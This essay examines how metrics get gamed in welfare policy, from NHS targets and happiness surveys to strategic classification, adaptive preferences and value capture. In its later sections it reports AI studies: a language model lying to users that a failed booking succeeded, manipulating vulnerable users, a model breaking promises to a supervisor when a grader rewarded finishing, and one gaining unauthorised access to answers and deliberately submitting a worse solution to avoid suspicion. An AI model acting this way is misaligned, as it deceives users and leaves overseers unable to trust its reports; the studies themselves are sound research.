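In Colombia, officials gained votes by changing other people's scores, but officials can also be scored themselves. From 2001, the English health service gave each of its organisations a single published star rating that summarised about 50 kinds of targets. Managers whose organisations did badly risked public embarrassment and dismissal. In *What's Measured Is What Matters*, Bevan and Hood (2006) compare this arrangement with Soviet production targets and describe three kinds of gaming common under the Soviet system.

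The ratchet effect occurs when this year's result determines next year's target, which gives officials a reason to hold back. A Soviet factory director who greatly exceeded the plan would face a much harder one the following year, so it was wiser to exceed it only slightly. An official responsible for a region's life satisfaction would have the same problem. If the mean rose to 7.5 instead of 7.3, the planner might set the next target at 7.6, so the official might save a popular project for later.

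A common target for all organisations avoids the ratchet effect, in which organisations hold back their results to keep future targets low, but it creates a threshold effect. Organisations below the target have a reason to improve, while those well above it can let their performance slip without penalty. Basing targets on past results reduces the threshold effect but strengthens the ratchet effect, so a government can't easily avoid both.

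The third is output distortion, which means meeting a target at the expense of something unmeasured. A planner does something similar when it closes the day centre to pay for heating, but here people do it knowingly. *What's Measured Is What Matters* also gives an example of following a target literally while defeating its purpose. English family doctors had a target of seeing patients within 48 hours. During the 2005 election campaign, a voter told Prime Minister Tony Blair that many local health bodies therefore refused to book appointments more than 48 hours ahead. This made the figures look better, but a patient who wanted to see the doctor the following week had to ring again later.

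Bevan and Hood accept that some staff are open about their failures. In 2000 St George's, a London hospital trust, reported its own poor results in heart and lung transplants and suspended the programme. Other staff try honestly to meet targets but don't advertise their failures, and some support the aims of the service but game the figures when they can. Honest managers may start to copy the gamers if they see them rewarded. Ministers who read that a hospital has met its targets can't tell whether care has improved, whether unmeasured care has suffered, or whether somebody has altered the data. According to *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?*, there was no usable data on much of the clinical quality of health care.

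The journalist Nicholas Timmins, whom LSE quotes, had no doubt that the targets worked, because waiting times in England fell "sharply and steadily". Shorter waits are a real benefit, so some gaming does not prove that patients would have been better off without targets. But because gaming occurs, a government should check reported waiting times against evidence that managers do not control, such as what patients say.

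### Bending a happiness index

*Political economy of happiness* (Frey and Gallus, 2013) describes how a national government can manipulate a happiness survey before anybody answers it. Asking about politics first can make people report less happiness, so the government can move those questions to the end. It can hold the survey in spring or on Valentine's Day. It can also redefine the population surveyed, leaving out prisoners or immigrants and including tourists.

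Officials can also manipulate the survey once it is under way. They can send reminders to people who have not replied in prosperous areas, but not in areas of high unemployment. They can then discard very low answers as outliers, claiming that the respondents were not serious. If the result is still disappointing, the government can switch to a different index, such as the U-index (the share of time that people spend feeling unhappy), and present it as a better measure. The crudest method is to delete unhappy responses and invent happy ones.

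Small changes would be enough to meet the regional target of 7.3. Suppose 500 people from the contented half of the region give a mean score of 8.0 and 500 from the other half give 6.4, for an overall mean of 7.2. If reminders bring in another 100 replies from the contented half, also averaging 8.0, the overall mean rises to 7.27, even though every answer is truthful. Or, if 15 of the original 1,000 people answered 0, discarding their replies would raise the mean to 7.31 and meet the target.

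*Political economy of happiness* concedes that researchers know little about how far governments manipulate statistics in general. It relies partly on economic examples, such as Argentina, whose official inflation rate was 9.7% when other estimates put it close to 24%. Frey and Gallus think happiness figures are more vulnerable because people can't check them against shop prices, as they can with inflation. However, if a statistical office publishes the question order, survey date and rules for outliers in advance, anyone can easily inspect them, and an independent office would have less reason to change them. The incentive to raise the index can also do good, as the paper acknowledges, since a government can raise it honestly by reducing unemployment.

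Frey and Gallus recommend publishing many indicators, including the unemployment rate and the distribution of income, to make manipulation easier to spot. A government would find it hard to distort all of them in the same direction. A planner that maximises a single index loses this protection unless officials compare its results with measures outside its objective.

### Rules that change their own data

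Computer scientists study this kind of gaming under the name strategic classification. Moritz Hardt and his co-authors described it in 2016 as a game in which an organisation chooses a rule for judging people, and people then change the features that the rule depends on. In the version that Björkegren and colleagues use, changing a behaviour becomes steadily harder the further someone goes, so people stop when more effort would no longer be worth the reward:

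observed behaviour = natural behaviour + β / c

Here β is the reward for each unit of the behaviour, c measures how hard the behaviour is to change, and doubling β doubles the amount of gaming.

In 2020 Juan Perdomo and his co-authors introduced the broader term "performative prediction" for cases in which using a prediction changes the data it is supposed to predict. This can happen without cheating. For example, a published forecast that a town will decline may persuade people to leave.

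A rule is stable if it already fits the data produced by its own use, so that refitting it would change nothing. A rule is optimal if it makes the smallest possible errors after people have responded to it. The stable rule and the optimal rule can be different.

Suppose an agency pays benefits to families whose incomes fall short of what they need. Half are $100 a month short and half are $200 short, but the agency sees only the shortfall that each family reports. It pays a fixed amount plus β dollars for each dollar of reported shortfall. In both groups, half of the families report honestly, and the other half know how to hide income and hide 200 × β dollars of it.

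If the agency fits its rule before anyone games it, it pays what families report, so β is 1. The gamers then hide $200 each and receive $200 too much. When the agency refits the rule to the new reports, it finds them much less informative and cuts β to 0.2. The gamers now hide only $40, so the reports look informative again and the next refit raises β to 0.86. The following one lowers it to 0.25. The swings shrink very slowly as β approaches its stable value of 0.5.

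The table compares the stable rule with a rule that has a β of 0.4. The fixed amounts are $50 and $74, so that the average payment is right in both cases.

| True shortfall | Type of family | Payment if β = 0.5 | Payment if β = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | Honest | $100 | $114 |
| $100 | Gaming | $150 | $146 |
| $200 | Honest | $150 | $154 |
| $200 | Gaming | $200 | $186 |
| Mean squared error | | 1,250 | 1,156 |

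The second rule is more accurate overall, although it makes some payments worse. It is also very close to the optimal rule, which has a β of about 0.42. But it is not stable, because if the agency used a β of 0.4 and refitted the rule to the reports that came in, the new estimate of β would be 0.61. The agency would have to reject this increase, since a higher β would encourage more gaming. The robust formula in Kenya similarly fits today's data less well but leads to better decisions later.

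Under the stable rule, an honest family that is $200 short receives the same $150 as a gaming family that is only $100 short. Gaming therefore harms honest people in need as well as the agency's budget.

Björkegren and colleagues simulated a harder case with three behaviours, in which refitting never produced a stable rule. Each new rule fitted the latest data well, then failed when people responded to it. One had a squared error of about 1.9 on the data used to fit it and about 1,490 in use. The robust rule had an error of about 7 in both cases. In simulations based on the Kenyan data, refitting worked better at first and nearly matched the robust method after about four rounds, but then got worse, slightly for income and more seriously for intelligence.

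A welfare planner that updates its model each year is doing this kind of refitting. A good fit to last year's data would not show that its next policy will work. With annual surveys, even four rounds of refitting would take four years.

### Citizens with AI advisers

Complicated formulas have been somewhat harder to game because people have limited time and skill at arithmetic. Björkegren and colleagues report in the 2026 online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* that focus groups had difficulty with decimals, so the researchers rounded the numbers and added a calculator. An AI adviser could do the arithmetic for everybody. It could read a published formula, ask a family about its circumstances and find the easiest way to qualify.

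A secret formula would be harder to game, but advisers serving thousands of families could gradually work it out by comparing applications with decisions. Björkegren and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report about a fraudster who did this by hand, using 30 SIM cards to study a lender's decisions for several months and then taking $30,000 in a day.

In the Kenyan experiment comparing hidden and disclosed formulas, some participants saw the formula and a calculator. Someone with a good adviser would be in much the same position, even if the agency had published nothing. An agency that relied on secrecy might then see its errors rise by something like the 23% in the experiment, without gaining the benefits of openness. The increase could be quite different for a benefit worth far more than the experiment's $10. The agency would do better to publish a robust formula from the start.

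The effect would also depend on who had an adviser. If every family in the benefits example hid exactly $200, the agency could correct for it by subtracting $200 from each report, and every payment would be right. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* makes the same point, that gaming does not reduce accuracy when everyone is equally good at it, although people still waste effort on it. Advisers might therefore do the most damage while only some families use them. But even with the same advice, families would not be equally able to game the score, because a family without a fridge can't improve its score by hiding one.

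Advisers could also make a robust formula out of date by making behaviours easier to change. An app that told people when to ring and for how long might make even complicated calling patterns easy to fake. In one simulation, Björkegren and colleagues built a robust rule while assuming that gaming was twice as hard as it really was and ignoring links between behaviours. Its error was more than five times that of a rule built on correct estimates, though still tiny compared with the ordinary rule's. An agency would need to keep repeating experiments like the one in Kenya to measure how easily people could game its formula.

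An adviser might tell a disabled man to declare medical costs he had forgotten, which would make his score more accurate. It might also help a family game the metric by telling them to leave their fridge with a neighbour on the day of the visit. Both kinds of advice would improve applicants' chances of getting help, so an agency that saw only a rise in successful applications could not tell how much of it came from gaming.

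Lying on a happiness survey already takes almost no effort, so advisers would not make it much easier, but they could tell people which answer would benefit them. If low scores brought a town more money and a tenth of respondents followed advice to lower their scores by two points, the mean would fall by 0.2. A robust formula would not help much, because it works by giving more weight to things that are hard to fake, and a satisfaction score contains none.

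## How a planner can raise the score without improving lives

A planner could raise the satisfaction score without improving anybody's life, even if every resident answered the survey honestly and every official recorded the answers correctly. It could change how the survey measures satisfaction, whom it counts, or what residents expect and want. It could also concentrate on people whose scores are easy to raise, whether or not they need help.

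A planner could raise the score without improving lives and without intending to deceive anyone. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), researchers trained a simple program whose reward depended only on the quality of its actions. Some actions also had a trait that tended to accompany high quality but did not affect the reward. The trait became more common during training, but became rarer when the researchers made it accompany low quality instead. A policy that lowers residents' expectations has a more direct advantage, because lower expectations themselves raise the score. Training could therefore make such policies more common even in a planner that has no concept of an expectation.

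### Changing the measurement

A planner that controlled the survey could discover by trial and error the tricks that governments can use to raise a happiness index. If interviews in spring brought higher scores, it would keep interviewing then, and its records would show a successful policy.

The wording of survey questions can also affect the score. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review evidence that people often form a preference while answering a question about it. In a classic experiment, people favoured a medical treatment more when they heard its survival rate than when they heard the equivalent death rate. Researchers sometimes influence answers on purpose. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), for instance, studies how to get people to express preferences in the form that a training algorithm assumes. If no wording is neutral,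 it is hard to tell whether a planner has distorted a survey or only chosen one of several reasonable wordings.

A planner could also raise the score without changing the survey, by controlling what people know when they answer it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task, the model tried to book a trip, but the booking tool failed and the users couldn't see the failure. Users tended to mark the model down for admitting the error, so it learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. A planner might similarly announce a new hospital just before the survey and its cancellation just after.

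### Changing who counts

Suppose three residents score 4, 6 and 8, for an average of 6. If the resident who scored 4 drops out of the survey, the average rises to 7, although nobody's life has changed.

The planner could raise the averages without deleting any records, by letting rents rise until the resident who scores 4 moved to the next region. The first region's average would then rise to 7. If the two people surveyed in the next region score 2 and 3, the newcomer would raise the average there from 2.5 to 3. Both averages would rise even though nobody had become more satisfied. The first region's average would also rise to 7 if the resident died instead of moving.

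A planner that maximised the total would have no reason to drop the first resident, since the total would fall from 18 to 14. But it could raise the total by attracting new residents with scores above zero, while doing nothing for the existing ones. Tracking the same three people wherever they live avoids both problems, though someone must still decide what to record when one of them dies.

### Favouring people whose scores are cheap to raise

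Suppose it costs £6,000 to raise a housebound pensioner's score from 3 to 4, and £1,000 to raise a healthy 30-year-old's from 7 to 8 with a gym membership. A planner with £6,000 would buy six gym memberships. This does improve lives, and a utilitarian might approve, though a prioritarian might not.

The score is misleading when a planner can raise it cheaply by changing how people answer rather than how they live. For example, a friendly letter from the mayor might lead some residents to add a point to their answers, which would make sending letters one of the cheapest ways to raise the score.

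Williams and colleagues found that a model can learn to single out such people. In another of their tasks, users told an AI therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Some simulated users were gullible or overdependent on the therapist, and they gave it good ratings when it encouraged them. Even when only 2% of users were like this, the model learned to recognise them from details of their background and encouraged them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. An auditor who read 50 random conversations would have about a 36% chance of seeing none with one of these users.

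The obvious remedies did not work reliably. Adding safety training improved the model's results on safety tests but reduced the harmful behaviour only a little. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The users were simulated, so the 2% figure does not show how many real people are vulnerable, but it suggests that a planner that can treat each resident differently could do harm that barely affects the average.

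### Lowering expectations

People's satisfaction depends partly on how their lives compare with their hopes. Suppose that the reported score follows a simple formula:

score = 5 + conditions − expectations

Conditions and expectations both start at 0, and the planner has a budget of 10. Improving conditions by one point uses 5 units of the budget, while lowering expectations by one point uses 2.

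| How the planner spends the budget | Conditions | Expectations | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing spent | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| All on conditions | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| Half on each | 1 | −2.5 | 8.5 |
| All on expectations | 0 | −5 | 10 |

Each unit of the budget raises the score by 0.2 points if spent on conditions, or 0.5 if spent on expectations. A planner that maximises the score will therefore spend the whole budget on expectations, which raises the score by 5 points without changing conditions.

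In practice, lowering expectations would probably get harder with each point. If the first point cost 2, the second 4 and the third 6, the planner would lower expectations by two points and spend the remaining 4 on conditions, for a score of 7.8. Conditions would improve by 0.8, whereas spending the whole budget on them could have improved them by 2.

The planner could lower people's expectations without propaganda. It could stop advertising benefits that people are entitled to, or publish frequent comparisons with poorer regions. The booking model in Williams and colleagues' experiment learned a similar tactic on a small scale. After failing to book, it sometimes asked users whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

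The planner would also avoid good policies that raise expectations. If a class on workers' rights improved conditions by one point and raised expectations by two, the score would fall from 5 to 4, and the planner would cancel the class.

Residents whose expectations have fallen may honestly report that they are more satisfied. A hedonist would count this as a real gain if the residents felt better. It would also be a gain on the simplest preference account, because they now have more of what they want, but an objective list theorist would see no improvement.

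### Adaptive preferences

Philosophers call wants that have shrunk to fit poor circumstances adaptive preferences. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) took its title from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster was concerned with how such preferences form. The fox stops wanting the grapes because they are out of reach, and doesn't notice that this is the reason. Sen was more concerned with their effect on measurement. As Ingrid Robeyns explains in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, he rejected happiness as a measure of wellbeing partly because someone hungry, homeless and ill can learn "to take pleasure in small mercies" and score highly.

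In *Women and Human Development*, Nussbaum describes meeting Jayamma, an Indian woman who worked at a brick kiln where women did heavier work than men for less pay. Jayamma didn't complain because she saw no chance of changing it. In a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, Nussbaum also talked to severely malnourished women whose village had no reliable clean water. Before a government awareness programme arrived, they had apparently felt no anger about this and did not think of themselves as malnourished. Afterwards they were much more discontented, and they washed more often, protected their food from flies, and demanded clean water and electricity.

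Nussbaum did not measure the women's satisfaction on a scale, but a planner maximising a satisfaction score could well have ended the programme, even though the women were pleased with the improvements and would not have chosen to go back. Asking them which life they preferred would have given a different answer from asking how satisfied they were.

It is hard to say how common this kind of adaptation is. Tania Burchardt's study of British people born in 1970, cited in Robeyns's LibreTexts chapter, found that past disadvantage strongly influenced whether 16-year-olds who could stay in full-time education chose to. But David Clark's review of research on poorer countries found only limited support for the adaptation argument. The philosopher Serene Khader warns that outsiders may mistake a lack of options for a lack of ambition, or fail to recognise a good life in an unfamiliar culture. Jayamma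 may have wanted equal pay all along and judged that she would lose her job if she protested.

Adaptation can also be healthy. A runner who loses a leg and takes up the piano has adapted to a misfortune, and few people would want her to keep longing for marathons. *The Many Faces of Hedonic Adaptation* argues that adaptation covers many processes, including coping strategies and support from other people. Bruckner, in *In defense of adaptive preferences*, argues that many adaptive preferences are fully rational. His test is whether the person endorses the preference on reflection. Terlazzo (2018), in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?*, argues that the same preference can be bad for someone from the standpoint of one period of her life and unobjectionable from that of another.

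Elster approved of people who deliberately adjust their wants to what is possible, which he called character planning. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, tries to explain why this is better than what the fox does. He argues that the fox's preference has an explanation of which the fox is necessarily unaware. If the fox admitted that he despised the grapes only because he couldn't reach them, the preference would be hard to keep. Colburn calls this covert influence and thinks it undermines autonomy, because the person has not decided on the preference for herself. An unconscious origin is not enough to make a preference objectionable, because hunger also has one and there is nothing wrong with wanting food. Bruckner (2011), in *Colburn on Covert Influences*, replies that Colburn's argument fails to show anything wrong with preferences formed through covert influence.

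Critics of Sen and Nussbaum also worry that if officials may discount what people say they want, they can impose their own ideas of a good life. *Amartya Sen as paternalist*, published by the IEA, a free-market think tank, sees a dangerous paternalism in Sen's discussion of adaptive preferences. *Well-being, preference formation and the danger of paternalism* notes that a stricter test for which desires count makes policies more likely to override the desires people actually have.

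Nussbaum replies that governments should give people the ability to live in certain ways without forcing them to use it. A woman who has access to a clinic can still decide not to go. Nussbaum also thinks desires are relevant to what is good, and that it matters that the women in Andhra Pradesh approved of the changes. However, she admits that her idea of choice is a moral ideal that doesn't describe the way many people live.

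The objection to paternalism also counts against a planner that lowers expectations, because a liberal who thinks officials should accept people's wants as they are has a strong reason to oppose a planner that changes them. This gives both sides some common ground. On Colburn's view, publicly announcing that hospital waits will stay long for two years would be less troubling than quietly withdrawing information about treatment, because patients would know why they had come to expect less only if there were an announcement.

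### When the planner can change the preferences that judge it

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) formalised this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. A standard reinforcement learning model uses one fixed function to score everything the system does. They replaced it with a set of functions, one for each state of mind a person might be in, and let the system's actions move the person from one state to another. The same action can then score well or badly depending on which state's function is used.

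In one paper's main example, an AI system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob doesn't want to see them, so the first one he is shown scores −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each one after that scores 100. A system that adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them will convert him if it looks at least three steps ahead.

Carroll and colleagues proved a more general result for simple cases in which the change is permanent. If influencing people leads to a higher average score than any option without influence, a system that looks far enough ahead will influence them, whatever the initial loss. Suppose that spending on living conditions gives a score of 7 every year, while a campaign to lower expectations annoys people and gives 2 a year for two years, then 10 every year after that. The spending has the higher total over five years (35 to 34), but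 the campaign has the higher total over six (44 to 42).

Shortening the planner's horizon only partly solves the problem, because some harmful influence raises the score immediately. Clickbait, for example, attracts people today but erodes their trust later, so only a system that optimises for later outcomes has an incentive to avoid it.

Carroll and colleagues then compared eight ways of deciding which state of mind should judge the system.

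| Whose judgement counts | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| The person at the end | Ignores any earlier objections to the influence |
| The person at the start | Can lock in views that the person would have outgrown |
| The person as they would have become without the system | Gives up on helping them do better than that |
| The person at each moment, if the system leaves their development unchanged | May allow little except inaction |
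| The person now, ignoring the future | Still rewards clickbait, and limits what the system can do |
| One state of mind that the designers consider correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| Every state of mind, all of which must find the result at least as good as inaction | Often allows only inaction |

Their main result is that all eight either risk undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical. Judging a system by the person's original wishes gives it no reason to make those wishes easier to satisfy, but it can still harm the person. In another example, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that followed his original wishes would push him into that life and keep him there.

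The unanimity rule in the last row does better in Andhra Pradesh than a satisfaction score would. The women approved of the programme afterwards, so the programme would pass as long as their earlier selves would not have minded it. The rule would fail for a policy that some of a person's possible selves would welcome and others would hate.

These examples are deliberately simple and assume that the designers know how people's preferences change. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the model could be adapted to the combined preferences of a society. But several of the eight rules compare the system with doing nothing, and it is unclear what doing nothing means for a government. For example, closing the schools would change what children grow up to want at least as much as running them does.

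Kanwal and Tran hold that AI systems can't avoid shaping preferences, so they focus on governing how preferences develop. They propose that changes in preferences should be coherent, grounded in knowledge, protected from manipulation and acceptable to the person on reflection. This allows for education and public health campaigns, which deliberately change what people want. But a planner good enough at changing what people want might also change what they accept on reflection, so their approval afterwards would be weak evidence that the change was good for them.

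### Whether trained models pursue the score

A model that pursues a high score behaves the same as one that pursues its users' aims as long as the score rewards what the users want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader (the automated process that scores the model's work) rewarded one style of code, while the company's leaders preferred another. In the other copy's documents, the two styles were swapped. If both copies wrote code in the style the grader supposedly rewarded, the score was influencing them more than the leaders' wishes.

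The researchers tested four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later versions more often followed the grader when it conflicted with the company's leaders, users or an invented EU law. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader.

Another test measured honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then either keep the promise or break it to finish the task.

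| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version was more honest than the other when it predicted that honesty would score well. A welfare planner with the same tendency would behave well only where the metric covered what mattered.

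Training a model to cheat on tests had a similar effect. In OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, this training raised the average shift towards the grader's preferred style from 33 to 86 percentage points. In Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points.

Højmark and colleagues also review evidence from other developers. Anthropic documented a case in which a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score might look suspicious. A monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned one. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* reports that current systems routinely take unintended actions to score well, but calls this behaviour "still somewhat incoherent".

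### How far the evidence carries over to policy planners

None of these experiments involved a policy planner. The o3 results come from a single training run and mostly from short coding tasks scored within minutes. A planner that learned only from an annual survey would have too few results to discover most of these tricks by trial and error. It could discover them faster in a simulation, but only if the simulated people had expectations that its policies could change. The workers in the AI Economist had no such expectations, and its planner could only set tax rates.

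The evidence is more relevant to a planner built on a general-purpose language model, which could carry over habits from earlier training. *Physics of RL*, which uses a toy mathematical model, suggests that training on a greater variety of tasks makes reward-seeking more likely. A language model that had learned to look for whatever its grader checks might treat the wellbeing survey as another grader. But a planner can go wrong without this habit, as in the example with a budget of 10, where simple arithmetic leads it to spend everything on expectations.

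Ministers would probably reject a proposal that the planner described as lowering people's expectations. They might be less suspicious of a proposal to close an awareness programme whose participants had become less satisfied three years running, since the figures would be accurate.

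## How a metric in use changes what people count as welfare or need

After twenty years of judging policies by satisfaction scores, ministers might approve that closure without suspicion. They might have come to treat satisfaction as welfare itself rather than a proxy for it. If so, the awareness programme would have failed by the only standard they still used.

A number can change how people think, whether or not it changes what the words "welfare" and "need" mean. People may adopt it as their own goal, come to fit the category it places them in, or give way in arguments to whoever can quote it.

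### Value capture

In *Value Capture* (2024), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes two people who wore step-counting Fitbits on a long European holiday. They turned down the opera because it involved too few steps, and cancelled dinners when they had not met their daily goal. Nguyen guesses that they never decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship, but followed the step count because it was clearer than anything else they cared about.

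Nguyen calls this value capture. It begins when someone whose values are rich, subtle or still forming encounters a simplified version of them in their surroundings. The simplified version then comes to dominate their reasoning, without their adapting it to their circumstances. People may agree to this, as they do when they buy a step counter for motivation. It can also happen to governments. The committee behind the Human Development Index published it with a long report in which it warned that the ranking was a gross oversimplification. According to the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, whom Nguyen cites, governments mostly ignored the report and tried to improve their rank, although no reward depended on it.

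People can use a metric without undergoing value capture. A walker who asks herself after a few months whether her body feels any better, and gives up the counter if it doesn't, still controls how she uses it. Nguyen also distinguishes wholesale capture, in which people come to describe their values differently, from application capture, in which they describe their values as before but use the metric to apply them. An academic may sincerely say that she pursues truth while judging each of her articles by its citations. Officials who define welfare as a flourishing life, then always approve the scheme with the most WELLBYs per pound, would be in the same position. Asking them what welfare means would not reveal the problem, because they would still give a good answer.

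Nguyen returned to the subject in his book *The Score*, published in January 2026. In *We're All Being Played By Metrics* (2026), a Science Friday interview about the book, he describes capture as a gradual drift. A pastor told him that his church had set up an internal leaderboard of baptisms. The pastors became competitive, and this pastor found himself writing livelier sermons to attract newcomers and paying less attention to his congregation's spiritual growth. Nguyen himself spent years writing the dry, technical papers that high-status philosophy journals liked, and became so miserable that he almost left the profession. Such stories are good evidence that capture happens, but not of how often it happens or how long it lasts.

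### Why numbers win arguments

Nguyen's explanation draws on the historian Theodore Porter. People in England once measured land in hides. A hide was enough land to support an average family, so it was smaller in a fertile valley than in poor country. This made it a better unit than the acre for a king who wanted to reward his soldiers equally, but only local people could say how big a hide was in their district. A distant official could administer acres without that knowledge. Porter argues more generally that numbers are easy to share between people who have little in common, because whoever produced them has removed the details that only locals would understand.

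Numbers have an advantage whenever someone has to justify a decision to strangers. Suppose the manager of a day centre for pensioners tells the finance department that one regular comes to argue about football with a man he has disliked for forty years, and that it keeps him going. A rival project reports a gain of 0.2 points of life satisfaction. The department can compare that gain with the figures in other bids, but somebody would have to know the two men to judge how much their arguments matter. Nguyen adds that people tend to believe what they find easy to take in, and that nearly everyone finds numbers familiar.

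The pressure remains even when people choose the metric themselves. In a slightly fictionalised example, Nguyen helped his university's humanities departments agree on what to demand from the administration. They settled on 5% more posts and a 20% increase in the representation of people of colour. He also wanted to press for creative work and a wider range of intellectual interests, but nobody could have tracked those over the years. Nguyen calls this value swamping, because the group helped set the target and still left out whatever it could not easily count.

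Nguyen argues that people captured by a metric lose the chance to adjust their values as they learn from living by them. When he took up rock climbing, he tried to advance up the standard scale of difficulty, and it made him miserable. He began to enjoy himself when he switched to looking for elegant climbs and moving with as much control as he could. A climber captured by the scale would have kept trying to advance up it. Nguyen doesn't base his argument on autonomy, partly because people often choose to be captured. He also doesn't think a better metric would solve the problem, because any measure that works across a large institution has to leave out local detail.

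He accepts that this trade-off is sometimes worth making, for instance to cut carbon emissions or raise vaccination rates. He suggests setting some values nationally and leaving others to communities or individuals. For example, a government might set a minimum indoor temperature for the whole country but let each town decide what its day centres are for.

Nguyen's definition of capture starts from rich and subtle values, but an official's idea of need may be neither rich nor subtle. A housing officer's strong sense of who deserves a flat may be mostly a dislike of single mothers. Replacing it with a crude points system could be an improvement, even if the officer then thinks only about points. When Flora Lichtman raised a similar objection about hiring in a Science Friday interview, Nguyen agreed that metrics offer clear and unbiased counts, and said that their power and their limits come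 from the same source.

### The law school rankings

The best-documented case of a metric changing a whole field is the ranking of American law schools. U.S. News & World Report began publishing annual rankings of graduate and professional schools in 1990. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder interviewed law school staff and students and studied what applicants wrote to one another online. According to their book *Engines of Anxiety*, as Nguyen summarises it, applicants had previously learned about schools by visiting, reading and talking to people. Some schools prepared students for corporate practice and others served poor communities nearby, so choosing between them made applicants think about what they wanted from the law. After the rankings appeared, most applicants based their choice mainly on them.

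For example, in *Rating the Rankings*, Sauder and Espeland's short account of the research for Contexts, a second-year student says that a prestigious school helps at every stage of a career. Asked how he defines "prestigious", he answers, "U.S. News & World Report. It's the only way to go."

The schools changed too. One dean said that before doing almost anything, staff asked how it would affect the ranking. Many schools spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on brochures for staff at other schools, who vote in the magazine's reputation survey and mostly throw the brochures away. Many also moved scholarship money from students who needed it to students with high test scores. The ranking did not measure need, so helping poorer students did not improve a school's rank.

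The deans' behaviour is weak evidence of value capture, because many resented the rankings and were only responding to incentives. Nguyen thinks the students are a clearer case, since most seemed to care about rank for its own sake. But a student who knows that employers read U.S. News has a practical reason to define prestige by rank, and interviews can't easily separate the two motives. There is also no comparison group of unranked law schools. The closest comparison is with business schools, which half a dozen prominent publications rank. Sauder and Espeland report that these schools have more freedom, because each can build its reputation around the ranking that suits it best. This suggests that a single dominant metric narrows people's goals more than several competing ones do.

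The rankings never won complete acceptance. In November 2022 Harvard Law School joined Yale in withdrawing from them, and Harvard's dean said the school could no longer reconcile its principles with the incentives the rankings created (Fortune, 2022). U.S. News then cut the combined weight of admission test scores and undergraduate grades from 20% to 9%, according to figures in The Harvard Crimson. It kept ranking the schools that had withdrawn, and Stanford and Yale shared first place in the 2025–2026 list, which TaxProf Blog's *Law Schools That Boycotted The U.S. News Rankings* (2025) reproduces.

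When a law professor's projection of the following year's U.S. News ranking had Yale and Harvard tied with Duke for fifth place, a writer for Above the Law (2025) treated it as a farce. The writer judged the ranking against a sense of which schools were best, whereas a reader wholly captured by the ranking would have concluded that Yale had got worse. Yet the same article credits U.S. News with spreading that sense of which schools were best beyond insiders.

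### Growing into a category

People may adopt someone else's measure of success, as the law school applicant does, but they can also change in response to being classified. The philosopher Ian Hacking called this the looping effect, in which classifying people changes them and those changes then alter the classification. His *Making Up People*, in the London Review of Books, illustrates it with multiple personality. Around 1970 a few American psychiatrists began to diagnose the condition. More unhappy people then showed the symptoms their doctors expected, and the symptoms grew stranger. At first a patient had two or three personalities, but within a decade the average was 17. Psychiatrists added this to the standard description, and therapists began trying to draw out more personalities.

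Hacking does not say that the patients were pretending or that every such condition is an invention. People whom doctors would now call high-functioning autists certainly existed in 1950, but nobody then could understand themselves that way or explain themselves that way to an employer or a friend. He also points out that welfare bureaucracies take part in the loop. School systems use criteria to find the children who need special help, and those criteria define what it is to be such a child.

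Something similar could happen with a need score. Suppose an agency offers weekly visits to pensioners who score highly for isolation on a questionnaire. A widow who had always thought of herself as private may begin to think of herself as isolated, join a group for isolated people and describe her days in the questionnaire's terms. She believes her answers, so she isn't gaming the score. If enough people change how they see themselves in this way, the agency will find more isolation than it expected, of a slightly different kind, and revise the questionnaire.

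Tsou (2025), in *Hacking on Looping Effects and Kinds of People*, argues that full loops are rarer than Hacking implies. A diagnosis of depression nearly always changes how the patient feels and behaves. But the definition of depression would need revising only if many patients changed in the same way, and by enough that it no longer fitted them. Where a category tracks something biological, it may stay the same whatever its members think of it. On this view, a diabetic's need for insulin is not subject to looping, because how he is classified does not affect how much insulin his body makes. Needs for company, supervision or "support" are more susceptible, since they depend partly on how people see themselves.

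### Who gets to say what people need

Hacking ends his list of forces that shape categories with resistance, as when gay people took back control of a classification that doctors had imposed on them. The political philosopher Nancy Fraser makes such struggles central to her account of need. In *Women, Welfare and the Politics of Need Interpretation*, Fraser (1987) objects that political debate about welfare usually concerns how much the state should do to meet people's needs and takes for granted what those needs are, which may be the most important thing in dispute.

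Fraser's case was the American welfare system. Unemployment insurance and similar programmes treated recipients as workers who had paid in and were entitled to the money. Other programmes, including food stamps and Aid to Families with Dependent Children, dealt with households that lacked a male earner, and women headed more than 81% of the families receiving that aid. Fraser argued that both sets of programmes assumed a family with a male breadwinner and a housewife, though fewer than 15% of American families then fitted that description. A single mother might have said that she needed childcare and a decent wage, but the system treated her as the head of a defective household in need of a supplement. Fraser held that the system's routine operation gave this interpretation an "aura of facticity" that discouraged people from questioning it.

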